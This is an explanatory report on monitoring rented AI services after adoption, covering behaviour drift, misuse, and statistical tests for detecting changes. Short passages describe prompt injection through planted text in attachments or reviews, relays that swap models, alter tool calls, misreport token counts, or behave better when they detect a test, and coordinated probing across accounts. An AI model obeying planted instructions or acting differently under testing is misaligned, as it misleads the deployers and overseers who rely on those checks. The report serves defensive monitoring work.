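# Monitoring third-party AI services after adoption for changed behaviour and misuse

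## What can change after a service is adopted, and who can see it

Monitoring after adoption means repeatedly measuring an AI service after an organisation starts using it, to notice when the service begins to respond differently or when people use it for things its rules forbid. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses the term more broadly, for any type of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation.

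In a third-party AI service, the provider runs a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) and can change it. The deployer is a separate company that rents access to the model through an application programming interface (API) and uses it for its staff or customers. The deployer usually tests the service once, before adopting it, but the service keeps changing afterwards.

### One request, layer by layer

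For example, an online furniture shop might have a support assistant built on a rented model. A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund.

First, the customers and their questions can change. The shop may get more refund disputes after a bad batch of tables, or questions in Polish after it opens in Poland. The shop's application then looks up the order, fetches the returns policy and attaches both to the customer's message. The shop controls this layer, but the people who monitor the assistant may not. If another department edits the policy page, the assistant's answers change immediately.

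The harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools, can also change. Here, one tool tracks parcels and another issues refunds. Some deployers write their own harness, while others use a provider's and get little warning of updates. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in this layer, including a lower default for how long the model reasons. The API was unaffected.

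The request may then pass through a relay, a reseller or gateway that forwards it to a model someone else runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay can read the whole exchange despite encryption, because it ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. The client cannot tell the provider's exact reply from a substitute. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how a relay operator can choose another model, edit the instructions or the answer, alter tool calls, and misreport usage. Ordinary maintenance can also change what the client receives. OpenRouter, a widely used relay, ignored one setting for reasoning effort on newer Claude models until 22 June 2026, when it began to pass it on. A shop that had already been sending that setting could get a different amount of reasoning from that day without changing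 its own code.

Providers screen requests and answers with filters, usually classifiers, which are smaller models that sort them into permitted and forbidden. A filter may stop a request, slow it down or send it elsewhere. OpenAI may hold back the start of a reply while it runs extra checks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands biology requests that trip its filter to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained filter that cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. The model's name stayed the same, but a pharmacy might find a different model answering many of its customers, while a furniture shop would hardly notice. Users can't always see such switches. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that downgraded answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user, which Anthropic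 had disclosed in a paragraph of a 319-page document. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that after protests Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

Behind the filters, the serving software assigns the request to a machine and turns the model's calculations into text. The router, the chips, the compiler and the code that picks each word can all change the result. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such faults from 2025. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same servers, so some customers met the fault repeatedly while others never saw it.

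The last component is the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. A provider can train them further, store them with fewer digits to save money (quantisation), or replace them with a smaller model's. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the changes a deployed model can undergo, along with new system prompts and new graphics processors. Some providers announce when they update a model under its old name, as OpenAI did in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. The model's answer then returns to the customer through the same layers as the request, and several of them can alter it.

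### What a pinned name guarantees

Many providers offer version-pinned names, which they promise will always refer to one fixed version of a model. This rules out the largest changes but doesn't cover everything that affects the service's behaviour. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay constant, but lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic as parts that can change. It names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause if a stable ID starts to behave differently. Some of Anthropic's older models also have short aliases, which look like pinned names but move to the newest snapshot.

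A pin also does nothing about the relay or the harness. Even the choice of interface can matter: *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* reports that fine-tuned models (models a customer has trained further on its own examples) behaved differently when called through a newer OpenAI interface. And a deployer who pins a version has to take the provider's word for it, unless it tests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, started from this gap: developers, researchers and regulators all rely on pinned endpoints staying the same, and existing checks cost too much to run regularly. (An endpoint is one address at which one provider serves one named model.)

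### Behaviour drift and its two sources

Behaviour drift is a lasting difference in how a deployed service responds, whatever its cause. A single odd answer or a ten-minute outage does not count. Drift is a service change if it comes from a change on the supply side, whether to weights, compression, prompts, filters, software, hardware or routing. It is input drift if the service has stayed the same but customers have begun to ask for different things.

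A change in the service and a change in the mix of questions can produce the same dip on a chart. Suppose the shop's assistant settles 90% of parcel questions and 60% of refund disputes. When it gets four parcel questions for every dispute, it settles 84% of all cases. After the bad batch of tables, the mix is half and half, and the figure falls to 75%. The assistant still handles each kind of question as well as before, so complaining to the provider would be a waste of time.

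A deployer can distinguish changes in its inputs from changes on the supply side by using probes, fixed requests that it sends repeatedly to see whether the answers change. If results on live traffic get worse while the probe answers stay the same, the inputs are the likelier cause. If the probe answers change too, something on the supply side has probably changed. However, probes can miss supply-side changes. A probe about table legs won't trigger a biology filter, and one short question can miss a fault that appears only in long conversations. Wu and colleagues also allow for a relay that detects a test and behaves better during it.

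The older literature on machine learning divides the demand side further. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on data protection, distinguishes data drift, a shift in the statistics of the inputs, from concept drift, a shift in the relation between an input and its correct answer. For example, if the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant's documents, the assistant will give customers the same answer as before, which is now wrong. Probes that look only for changed answers will miss this, so somebody has to update the answer key. An overall score can also hide a shift. The same text cites Kore and colleagues (2024), who found that a dedicated drift detector caught a change in data caused by Covid-19 that overall accuracy did not reveal.

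### Misuse and its main forms

Misuse of a deployed service is use that breaks the deployer's rules, the provider's rules or the law. In the simplest case, a legitimate user breaks them. For example, a customer with a real order might get the furniture assistant to write malware or persuade it to give a refund the customer isn't owed.

In a second form, someone other than the account holder uses the account, either by stealing the shop's API key, the secret string that authorises its requests, or by buying access from the holder. Relays are one place where keys leak. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues of 428 relays, 18 of which abused credentials passing through them. Resale is common enough to have reached the scientific literature. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026)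 traced 17 unofficial services to 187 research papers. These services sold access through their own credentials, against providers' terms. Most of the buyers probably meant no harm, but one such account hides many unknown users from the provider.

Coordinated groups divide misuse among several accounts. Twenty accounts might each ask the furniture assistant one innocent-looking question about how it checks photographs of damage, then combine the answers to learn how to fake a claim. Anyone who reviews the conversations one at a time will find nothing suspicious. If the group uses many deployers' services, only the provider has a chance of linking the conversations.

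The fourth form, prompt injection, does not require a malicious user. An attacker plants instructions in something the service will read, such as an attachment, a web page or a product review, and the model follows them. This makes blame harder to assign, because filters check the planted text along with the rest. Anthropic warns that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. The deployer faces a similar problem when a relay inserts its own tool call, as 9 of the 428 did, because no customer requested the resulting action.

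### Tokens, temperature and chance

To compare answers over time, a monitor has to allow for the fact that a model rarely answers twice in the same words. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature, a setting written T, controls how far the draw favours the leader. With z for a token's score, the probability of token i is

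P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1. It picks "Yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and as the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%. The log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of a token's probability, by convention at temperature 1. For "Yes" it is about −0.31. The logprob carries more information than the token itself. If the 73% slipped to 70%, someone reading only the answers would need a great many of them to notice, but the logprob would change immediately.

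Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, the batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size can change the order of the sums. When two tokens nearly tie, a rounding difference decides which one is chosen, and the answers differ from that point on. In the lab's own test, as *GYROval* (2026) reports it, 1,000 identical runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. Software that keeps the order of the sums fixed reduced that to one. Some newer models ignore the temperature setting altogether. OpenRouter notes this for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026)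 quotes DeepSeek's documentation to the same effect for its reasoning model.

A changed answer is weak evidence of a changed service. A monitor can instead compare two sets of answers using a change test, which is a statistical test of whether both sets come from the same distribution. Such a test can miss a real change (a false negative) or raise an alarm when nothing has changed (a false positive). The false positive rate is the share of unchanged services, or of harmless conversations, that a monitor wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 1%, an hourly check, which runs 8,760 times a year, would produce about 88 false alarms a year for a service that never changed.

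A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, which makes detectors hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen changed case a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. In their work on logprobs, Chauvin and colleagues use 0.9 as the mark of good detection. The AUC does not measure how many false alarms a deployer will get at the threshold it chooses.

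### Who sees which signal

No party sees everything. The customer sees one conversation; the others see different slices of many.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Deployer | Relay | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Very small service changes | Only if the endpoint returns them | Only if the provider returns them | Yes |
| Answers to probes | Service change | Yes, as can any outsider with an account | Yes, with its own probes | Yes, with its own probes |
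| Scores on the deployer's own tasks | Drift that matters to the business | Yes | No | Only if the deployer shares them |
| Refusal rate | Filter changes, misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length, latency and cost | Changes in reasoning, routing or billing | Yes, but token counts come from the seller | Yes | Yes, up to its own door |
| Tool calls | Misuse, planted instructions | Yes, with their real effects | Calls and results that pass through it | Calls and results sent to the model |
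| User complaints | Faults that tests missed | Yes, usually first | Rarely | If users or deployers report them |
| Account and payment data | Stolen accounts, groups | For its own customers | For the deployers it serves | For its direct customers |
| Model activations (the model's internal numbers during a request) | Possible signs of misuse or changed processing | No, unless it runs the model itself | No | Yes |

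Logprobs are the most sensitive outside signal, but they are often missing. In their 2025 survey of OpenRouter, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach. The model's reasoning can also be hidden from deployers. Claude Opus 5.5 returns its reasoning blocks empty by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Refusals that come from a filter are easier to count, because Anthropic marks them with a stop reason of "refusal". A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text, and someone has to classify it. Cost figures are reliable only if the service reports token counts accurately. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests.

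Few of these signals point to a single cause. If the furniture assistant's refusals double in a week, the provider may have tightened a filter, more customers may be trying requests it isn't meant to fulfil, or somebody may have planted a hostile sentence in a document that the assistant reads every time. An investigator can often tell these causes apart by reading the trace, which is the full record of an interaction, with its messages, tool calls and tool results. The deployer is usually best placed to keep that record.

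The provider cannot see everything either. According to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the problem conversations, and early complaints looked like ordinary ones. A provider also cannot tell a deployer's customers apart unless the deployer labels them. OpenRouter warns that requests without a user identifier share one identity upstream, so a block that one person triggers can affect the whole account. OpenAI may likewise suspend an entire organisation's access to certain models over suspicious cybersecurity traffic if the organisation sends no such identifiers. Deployers can fix this by sending a stable pseudonym for each end user, such as a scrambled email address. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all accept these. The provider can then see that one pseudonymous customer keeps probing for malware,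 and the deployer can look up who that customer is and what else they have done.

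## What statistics allows a monitor to detect

Let P be the distribution behind the responses from a reference period, and Q the distribution behind later ones. The null hypothesis of a change test is that P = Q, meaning that nothing has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wrote this out for whole answers. Their auditor chooses a distribution of prompts, π, that resembles the task it cares about, draws prompts x from it and collects answers y from both sides. The hypotheses are

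H₀: π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for all x and y

H₁: the two sides differ for some x and y

The auditor fixes the false positive rate α, often at 5%, and then aims for as much power as possible, where power is the probability of an alarm when the service has changed. The choice of prompt distribution π limits which changes the test can detect. If every prompt is in English, the test cannot detect a change that affects only Polish answers.

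If a model's weights are published, the auditor can run the model itself and use those answers as P, instead of past answers from the service. The auditor can then test whether a commercial endpoint serves the same model.

The main difficulty is the number of possible answers. Llama 3, one of the models Gao and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a single prompt has about 10²⁵⁵ possible fifty-token answers. No sample can cover them all. Every practical method therefore first reduces each answer to something smaller, and the reduction determines which changes the method can detect.

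### Comparing log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues look only at the first token of the answer and at the logprobs that come with it. Their log probability tracking works like this:

1. Send the same tiny prompt, the single letter "x", N times in each period and ask for one token of output. Each reply lists the logprobs of the top few tokens, between 5 and 20 of them depending on the provider.
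2. Collect every token that appears in any reply. Where a reply lacks one of them, fill in the lowest logprob in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.
3. For each token i, average its logprob over the N replies of each period. This gives ā_i(1) and ā_i(2).
4. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|.
5. Pool the 2N replies, shuffle them into two random groups of N, and compute S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S comes out at least as large as the real one.

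If the service hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the real S should be typical of the values we get by shuffling them. If only 1% of shuffles give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01 and a test at the 5% level raises an alarm.

The model in the previous section answers "Yes" 73% of the time and "No" 27%. If an update changes this to 70% and 30%, the logprob of "Yes" falls from −0.31 to −0.36 and that of "No" rises from −1.31 to −1.20. The differences are 0.04 and 0.11, so S is about 0.08. Ten replies from each period are plenty to detect this if the logprobs vary by 0.01 between identical requests, but useless if they vary by 0.5. Someone who counted only the answers would need more than 3,000 from each period for a good chance of detecting the same change.

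Shuffling is valid only if replies from the two periods would be interchangeable if the model had not changed. Server load can break that assumption, because the same model may give slightly different logprobs on a quiet night and a busy afternoon. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored live endpoints every hour, they therefore used a much less sensitive rule. They compared each block of 24 hourly replies with the block next to it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical listed token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The drop from 73% to 70% would never trigger that rule, although the underlying test can easily detect it.

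### Comparing whole answers

When an endpoint returns no logprobs, the auditor has only text. Gao and colleagues compare text with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that needs only a way to score how similar two answers are. This similarity score is the kernel, k. With y and y′ drawn from P, and z and z′ drawn from Q,

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

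The first two terms are the average similarity within each side, and the last is the average similarity across sides. If P = Q, answers from different sides are as alike as answers from the same side, and the result is zero.

Suppose the furniture assistant used to offer a refund for a cracked leg 90% of the time and a replacement 10% of the time, but now offers a refund 60% of the time and a replacement 40%. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two old answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new answers with probability 0.52, and an old and a new answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. In practice, the auditor estimates these probabilities from its samples, comparing only answers to the same prompt, and gets a p-value by shuffling as before. If it has unlimited access to P, it can instead draw both samples from P many times to see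 how large the MMD gets by chance.

Exact matching works for one-word answers but fails for long ones, because a small sample is unlikely to contain two identical long answers, whether or not the service has changed. Gao and colleagues got the most power from a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. This kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can't distinguish a service that answers "red table" or "blue chair" from one that answers "red chair" or "blue table", if each picks evenly between its two answers. With a coarser kernel that records only whether an answer is correct, the test detects only changes in accuracy. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this the trade-off between sensitivity and breadth in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. A narrow measure quickly finds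 the change someone expected but may miss all others, while a broad one finds more kinds of change but takes longer.

The same distance applies to agents. *AgentProv* (2026) records which tool an agent picks in each template situation and compares the frequencies. With exact matching as the kernel, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new frequencies. In the refund example, that is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, as before.

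Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use classical statistics instead. They ask simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number from a list, because models have stable and distinctive preferences even there. For each question they compare the relay's answer counts with the official API's, using a chi-squared test, the textbook test for tables of counts. They then combine the p-values p_1 to p_J of the J questions:

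T = (1/J) Σ_j tan[π(½ − p_j)]

Here π is the constant 3.14. The tangent turns a p-value near 0.5 into a number near zero and a very small p-value into a very large number. If four of five questions give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, T is about 64, which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.005. One revealing question is enough to make the combined p-value small, whereas an ordinary average of the five p-values would be 0.4. This helps detect a relay that recognises some of the test questions and sends only those to the real model.

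A relay that swaps the model for only a fraction of requests is harder to catch. If it sends a share w to a substitute, each answer's frequency shifts only w times as far as under a full swap, so the MMD shrinks by w² and the sample needed for the same power grows by about 1/w². Catching a 10% swap therefore takes about 100 times as many requests as catching a full one. The same applies to accidental faults. At its worst, the fault at Anthropic misrouted 16% of a model's requests, and an outside tester would have needed about 40 times as many samples to detect it at that rate as to detect a complete replacement.

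### Prompts on which two tokens tie

An auditor without logprobs can still get high sensitivity by choosing the right prompts. In their work on token-efficient detection, Chauvin and colleagues look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature near zero, the model picks among the tied tokens more or less at random, and a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie.

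With two tokens, the reason takes only a little algebra. Let p be the probability of the first token, and suppose an update raises its score by a small amount d relative to the other. At temperature T the probability moves by about p(1 − p)d/T. A single answer is a coin flip with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the movement by the standard deviation and squaring gives the signal-to-noise ratio

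SNR² = p(1 − p) d² / T²

If the tokens tie, p stays at ½ however low the temperature goes. The top of the fraction is fixed at d²/4, the bottom shrinks towards zero, and the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads by a gap g, the runner-up's probability falls roughly like exp(−g/T). That shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio goes to zero. This table shows what a rise of d = 0.01 does to the first token's probability:

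| Temperature | Tied tokens | First token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.9955% → 99.9959% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

Chauvin and colleagues prove the general case for any number of tokens, where p(1 − p)d² becomes the variance of the score changes across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. They also show that for small changes and many samples, this ratio alone determines how often the best possible test misses a change. At temperature 1, an auditor who already knows the old probability exactly would need about 250,000 answers to the tied prompt in the table for 80% power at the 5% level. At temperature 0.01, the auditor would need fewer than 30. Lowering the temperature this far helps only on a tie. For the prompt with a gap of 1, the most informative temperature is about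 0.4, and at much lower temperatures the change becomes hard to detect.

Rounding makes some scores equal and server noise blurs the difference between others, so ties occur in practice even though scores are real numbers and in theory should never tie exactly. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on about three quarters of the commercial endpoints they searched. They sent many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. A two-way tie gives the same answer three times with probability ¼, so the search misses a quarter of such ties, but three tries still require the fewest requests per border input found. A fourth try would lower that number only if more than three quarters of all prompts were border inputs.

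Once the auditor has a border input, the test is almost trivial. It collects n₁ answers as a reference and n₂ answers later, and raises an alarm if any token appears in one set and not in the other. Chauvin and colleagues call the set of possible tokens the support, so this is a test for a support mismatch. If k tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the only way to get a false alarm is for one of the samples to miss a token by luck:

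P(false alarm) ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

If the service has changed, the auditor misses it only when every answer, old and new, is a token that both versions can produce. Let q₁ be the share of the old tokens that the new version can also produce, and q₂ the share of the new tokens that the old version could produce. Then

P(miss) ≤ q₁^n₁ × q₂^n₂

When two tokens are tied, a change usually breaks the tie, so the new version gives only one of them. Then q₁ is ½ and q₂ is 1. With 50 reference samples, the chance of a miss is ½⁵⁰ and the first term of the false-alarm bound is 2 × ½⁵⁰, both of which are negligible. The second term depends on the number of new samples. With three, it is 2 × ½³, or 25%, because three fair coin flips all agree one time in four. With ten, it is 2 × ½¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

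Chauvin and colleagues prove that with n samples on each side, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test for this kind of change add up to at least ½ⁿ⁺¹. The support test is within a constant factor of this optimum, so no other test would do much better.

These figures depend on the tie being even. If the split is 90 to 10, three new answers miss the rarer token 73% of the time and ten miss it 35% of the time. Adding prompts also raises the strict rule's false-alarm rate. With five border inputs, three samples each and an alarm for any mismatch, the rate is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Chauvin and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a graded one in their experiments. For each prompt, they measured the total variation distance between old and new answers (half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency), then averaged it over the five prompts.

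### Testing every hour

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, an hourly monitor that takes ten samples on an even tie produces about 17 false alarms a year. If the service really changes once a year, 17 out of 18 alarms are false. At the conventional 5% level, even a daily test is more likely than not to raise a false alarm within two weeks. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* that the guarantee of an ordinary test covers only one look at the data, while a monitor tests repeatedly.

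The simplest remedy is a persistence rule, under which the monitor raises an alarm only after several positive tests in a row. Requiring two positive hours in a row reduces false alarms from 17 a year to about one every 30 years. Chauvin and colleagues used such a rule when they monitored live endpoints with border inputs. They sampled once a day and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. If nothing has changed and each prompt's two answers are equally likely, the average distance reaches 0.5 only when all five prompts give three identical answers on the same day, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

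Persistence rules miss faults that last only an hour or that come and go. The arithmetic also assumes that errors in different tests are independent, which is optimistic if the samples share a busy server. That assumption fails completely if the reference is at fault. Suppose a prompt produces a second token 2% of the time. Fifty reference samples will miss that token in about a third of cases, and the monitor will then treat every later appearance of it as a change. This error persists over days of testing, so correcting it requires a fresh reference.

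A persistence rule also throws away information, because a test that just misses the threshold counts for as little as one with no sign of change. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, adds up small deviations instead. Let x_i be the i-th measurement, as the number of standard deviations by which it is worse than normal. Then

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + x_i − a), starting from C_0 = 0

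with an alarm when C_i exceeds a limit h. The allowance a pulls the sum back towards zero in normal times. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the usual choice for a is half the shift one wants to catch, so ½ for a shift of one standard deviation.

Suppose the shop's daily success rate is worse than normal by 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.3, 1.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.0 standard deviations on eight successive days. No single day is remarkable. With a = ½, the sum after each day is 0.7, 1.0, 2.0, 1.8, 3.2, 3.8, 4.7 and 5.2, so with h = 5 the alarm comes on the eighth day.

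Statisticians describe such charts by their average run length, the average number of measurements before an alarm. JMP, a maker of statistics software, compares the CUSUM with the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm only when a single measurement is three standard deviations off:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart: measurements until alarm | CUSUM (a = ½, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
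| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects small lasting shifts about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms, but the Shewhart chart is slightly better for sudden large shifts. A gap of 465 measurements between false alarms lasts about 15 months with daily checks but only 19 days with hourly checks, so an hourly monitor needs a higher limit. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts as a possible improvement on their rule for logprobs.

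The figures in the table assume well-behaved measurements with a known average. A newer family of methods, testing by betting, needs fewer assumptions. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each response arrives, bets that the service has changed. The odds are fair, so if nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that, in that case, the chance of the bettor's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often someone checks it.

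On a prompt where tokens A and B are equally likely, a simple bettor stakes half its money on A each time. Each A multiplies its money by 1.5 and each B halves it. If an update breaks the tie so that every answer is A, the bettor's money passes 20 after eight answers. Staking everything would get there in five, but the first B would leave the bettor with nothing. Richter and colleagues apply the idea to any behaviour that a program can score between 0 and 1, such as toxicity. They send each new prompt to both the old and the new model, and a small neural network trained on the earlier rounds sets each bet on the difference in scores. A deployer may find this hard to copy because the old model is often no longer available by the time the deployer suspects a change. The deployer would then have to bet against a limited supply of stored answers.

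Betting for months on an unchanged service has a drawback, too. The bettor loses most of its money, and when a change finally comes it has to earn everything back first. Zhou and colleagues use a method called an e-detector that avoids this by starting a new game with one fresh unit at every step. In the Shiryaev–Roberts version the monitor tracks the total wealth M over all the games:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ_t r_t)

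Here r_t is the return on the latest response and λ_t is the fraction staked. The guarantee now applies to the average run length. With an alarm at M = 1/α, false alarms occur on average no more than once every 1/α steps. An hourly monitor limited to an average of one false alarm a year needs a threshold of 8,760, the number of hours in a year. With the half-stake bettor described above and one request an hour, M passes 8,760 at most 20 hours after the tie breaks towards A. Running a second game on B, with half the money in each, covers a break in either direction and takes 22 hours. The support test would raise its alarm within the hour, but it used ten requests an hour and produced 17 false alarms a year. Betting on one request an hour therefore reduces both requests and false alarms, but delays detection by most of a day.

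Setting fair odds requires knowing how the service behaved before the change. Zhou and colleagues estimate this from a calibration set of old responses, so their guarantee is only approximate. It improves as the set grows, and 30 responses were enough in their tests. The bettor can change what it looks for as data arrive, provided that it fixes each bet before seeing the next response and doesn't use the calibration set to choose the bet. A language model can propose concepts that seem to have become more common. This eases the trade-off between sensitivity and breadth, since nobody has to guess in advance what will change.

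### How many tasks reveal a fall in quality

A deployer usually cares less about whether the service has changed at all than about whether it does its work worse. Noticing this takes a larger sample than most people expect. Suppose the shop grades a number of independent tasks in each of two periods. To detect a fall from a success rate of p₁ to p₂ at 5% significance with 80% power, it needs in each period

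n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the bracket is 0.2175 and the squared gap is 0.0025, which gives about 680 tasks per period. A fall to 87% requires about 1,770 and a fall to 89% nearly 15,000, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A shop that grades 100 conversations a week needs about seven weeks on each side of a change to detect a five-point drop reliably, so finding no drop after two weeks is very weak evidence that there was none.

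Using the same tasks in both periods cuts these numbers considerably. Some tasks are easy and some are hard, and with fresh tasks each time, luck in the draw adds noise. With the same tasks, whatever comes out the same both times drops out of the comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the formula, in which the bracket becomes

σ² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

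where ρ is the correlation between the two results on the same task. An equivalent way to get σ² is to take the share of tasks whose result flips and subtract the squared gap. Imagine that of every 100 tasks, 8 go from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, so that the success rate falls from 90% to 85%. Then σ² is 0.11 − 0.0025, or 0.1075, and about 340 tasks suffice, each run twice. If 5 tasks in 100 go wrong and none improves, about 150 are enough. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes, the variance can fall to zero when the two sets of results are perfectly correlated, and the gain costs nothing beyond a better analysis.

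On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of one service will probably agree more often than two different models do, so a deployer may see a larger reduction. Kotawala also warns against allowing for pairing by multiplying a calculator's sample size by 1 − ρ. Several popular calculators return the size of only one of two separate groups, so this gives about half the number needed. In one worked case, it gave 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

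Asking each question several times also helps, since some of the noise comes from the model's own randomness. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less, because they don't reduce the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions.

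All of these formulas count independent tasks. Thirty complaints about the same batch of tables are closer to one task than to thirty, since an assistant that mishandles one will probably mishandle the rest. When Kotawala allowed for grouping by subject on a large benchmark, the number of neighbouring pairs in the top ten whose ranking the data couldn't support rose from four out of nine to six. Checking continuously instead of once also raises the threshold that a difference has to clear, and in the same analysis it roughly doubled it.

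Pairing works only on a fixed test set. Live conversations never repeat exactly, so a deployer that grades live traffic needs the larger samples of an unpaired comparison, and also has to check that the mix of questions hasn't shifted.

### Finding rare misuse

A misuse monitor classifies conversations one at a time, and its main statistical problem is that almost all of them are harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It will flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. At five minutes each, reading every flagged conversation would take one reviewer about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks.

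With h for the harmful share, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

precision = r h / (r h + f (1 − h))

When the base rate h is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on how the false positive rate f compares with h. Raising recall from 90% to 100% adds ten true flags but removes none of the 10,000 false ones. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. At this base rate, even a monitor with a very high AUC can overwhelm its reviewers with false flags.

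A second stage helps because it checks only the conversations the first stage flagged. These are about 1% of the traffic, so the second stage can cost up to 100 times as much per conversation without exceeding the first stage's total cost. If it also has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first stage's, it flags 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones. Nearly half of the flagged conversations are then harmful, but the second stage misses nine harmful ones that the first had caught.

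However, it is optimistic to assume that the two stages make unrelated errors. The harmless conversations that reach the second stage are those the first wrongly flagged, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a locksmith's question about locks, and the second may wrongly flag them too. If it wrongly flags 20% of them, it returns about 2,000 false flags with its 81 true ones, and precision is back to 4%. A second stage helps most when it uses different evidence, such as the full trace instead of a single message.

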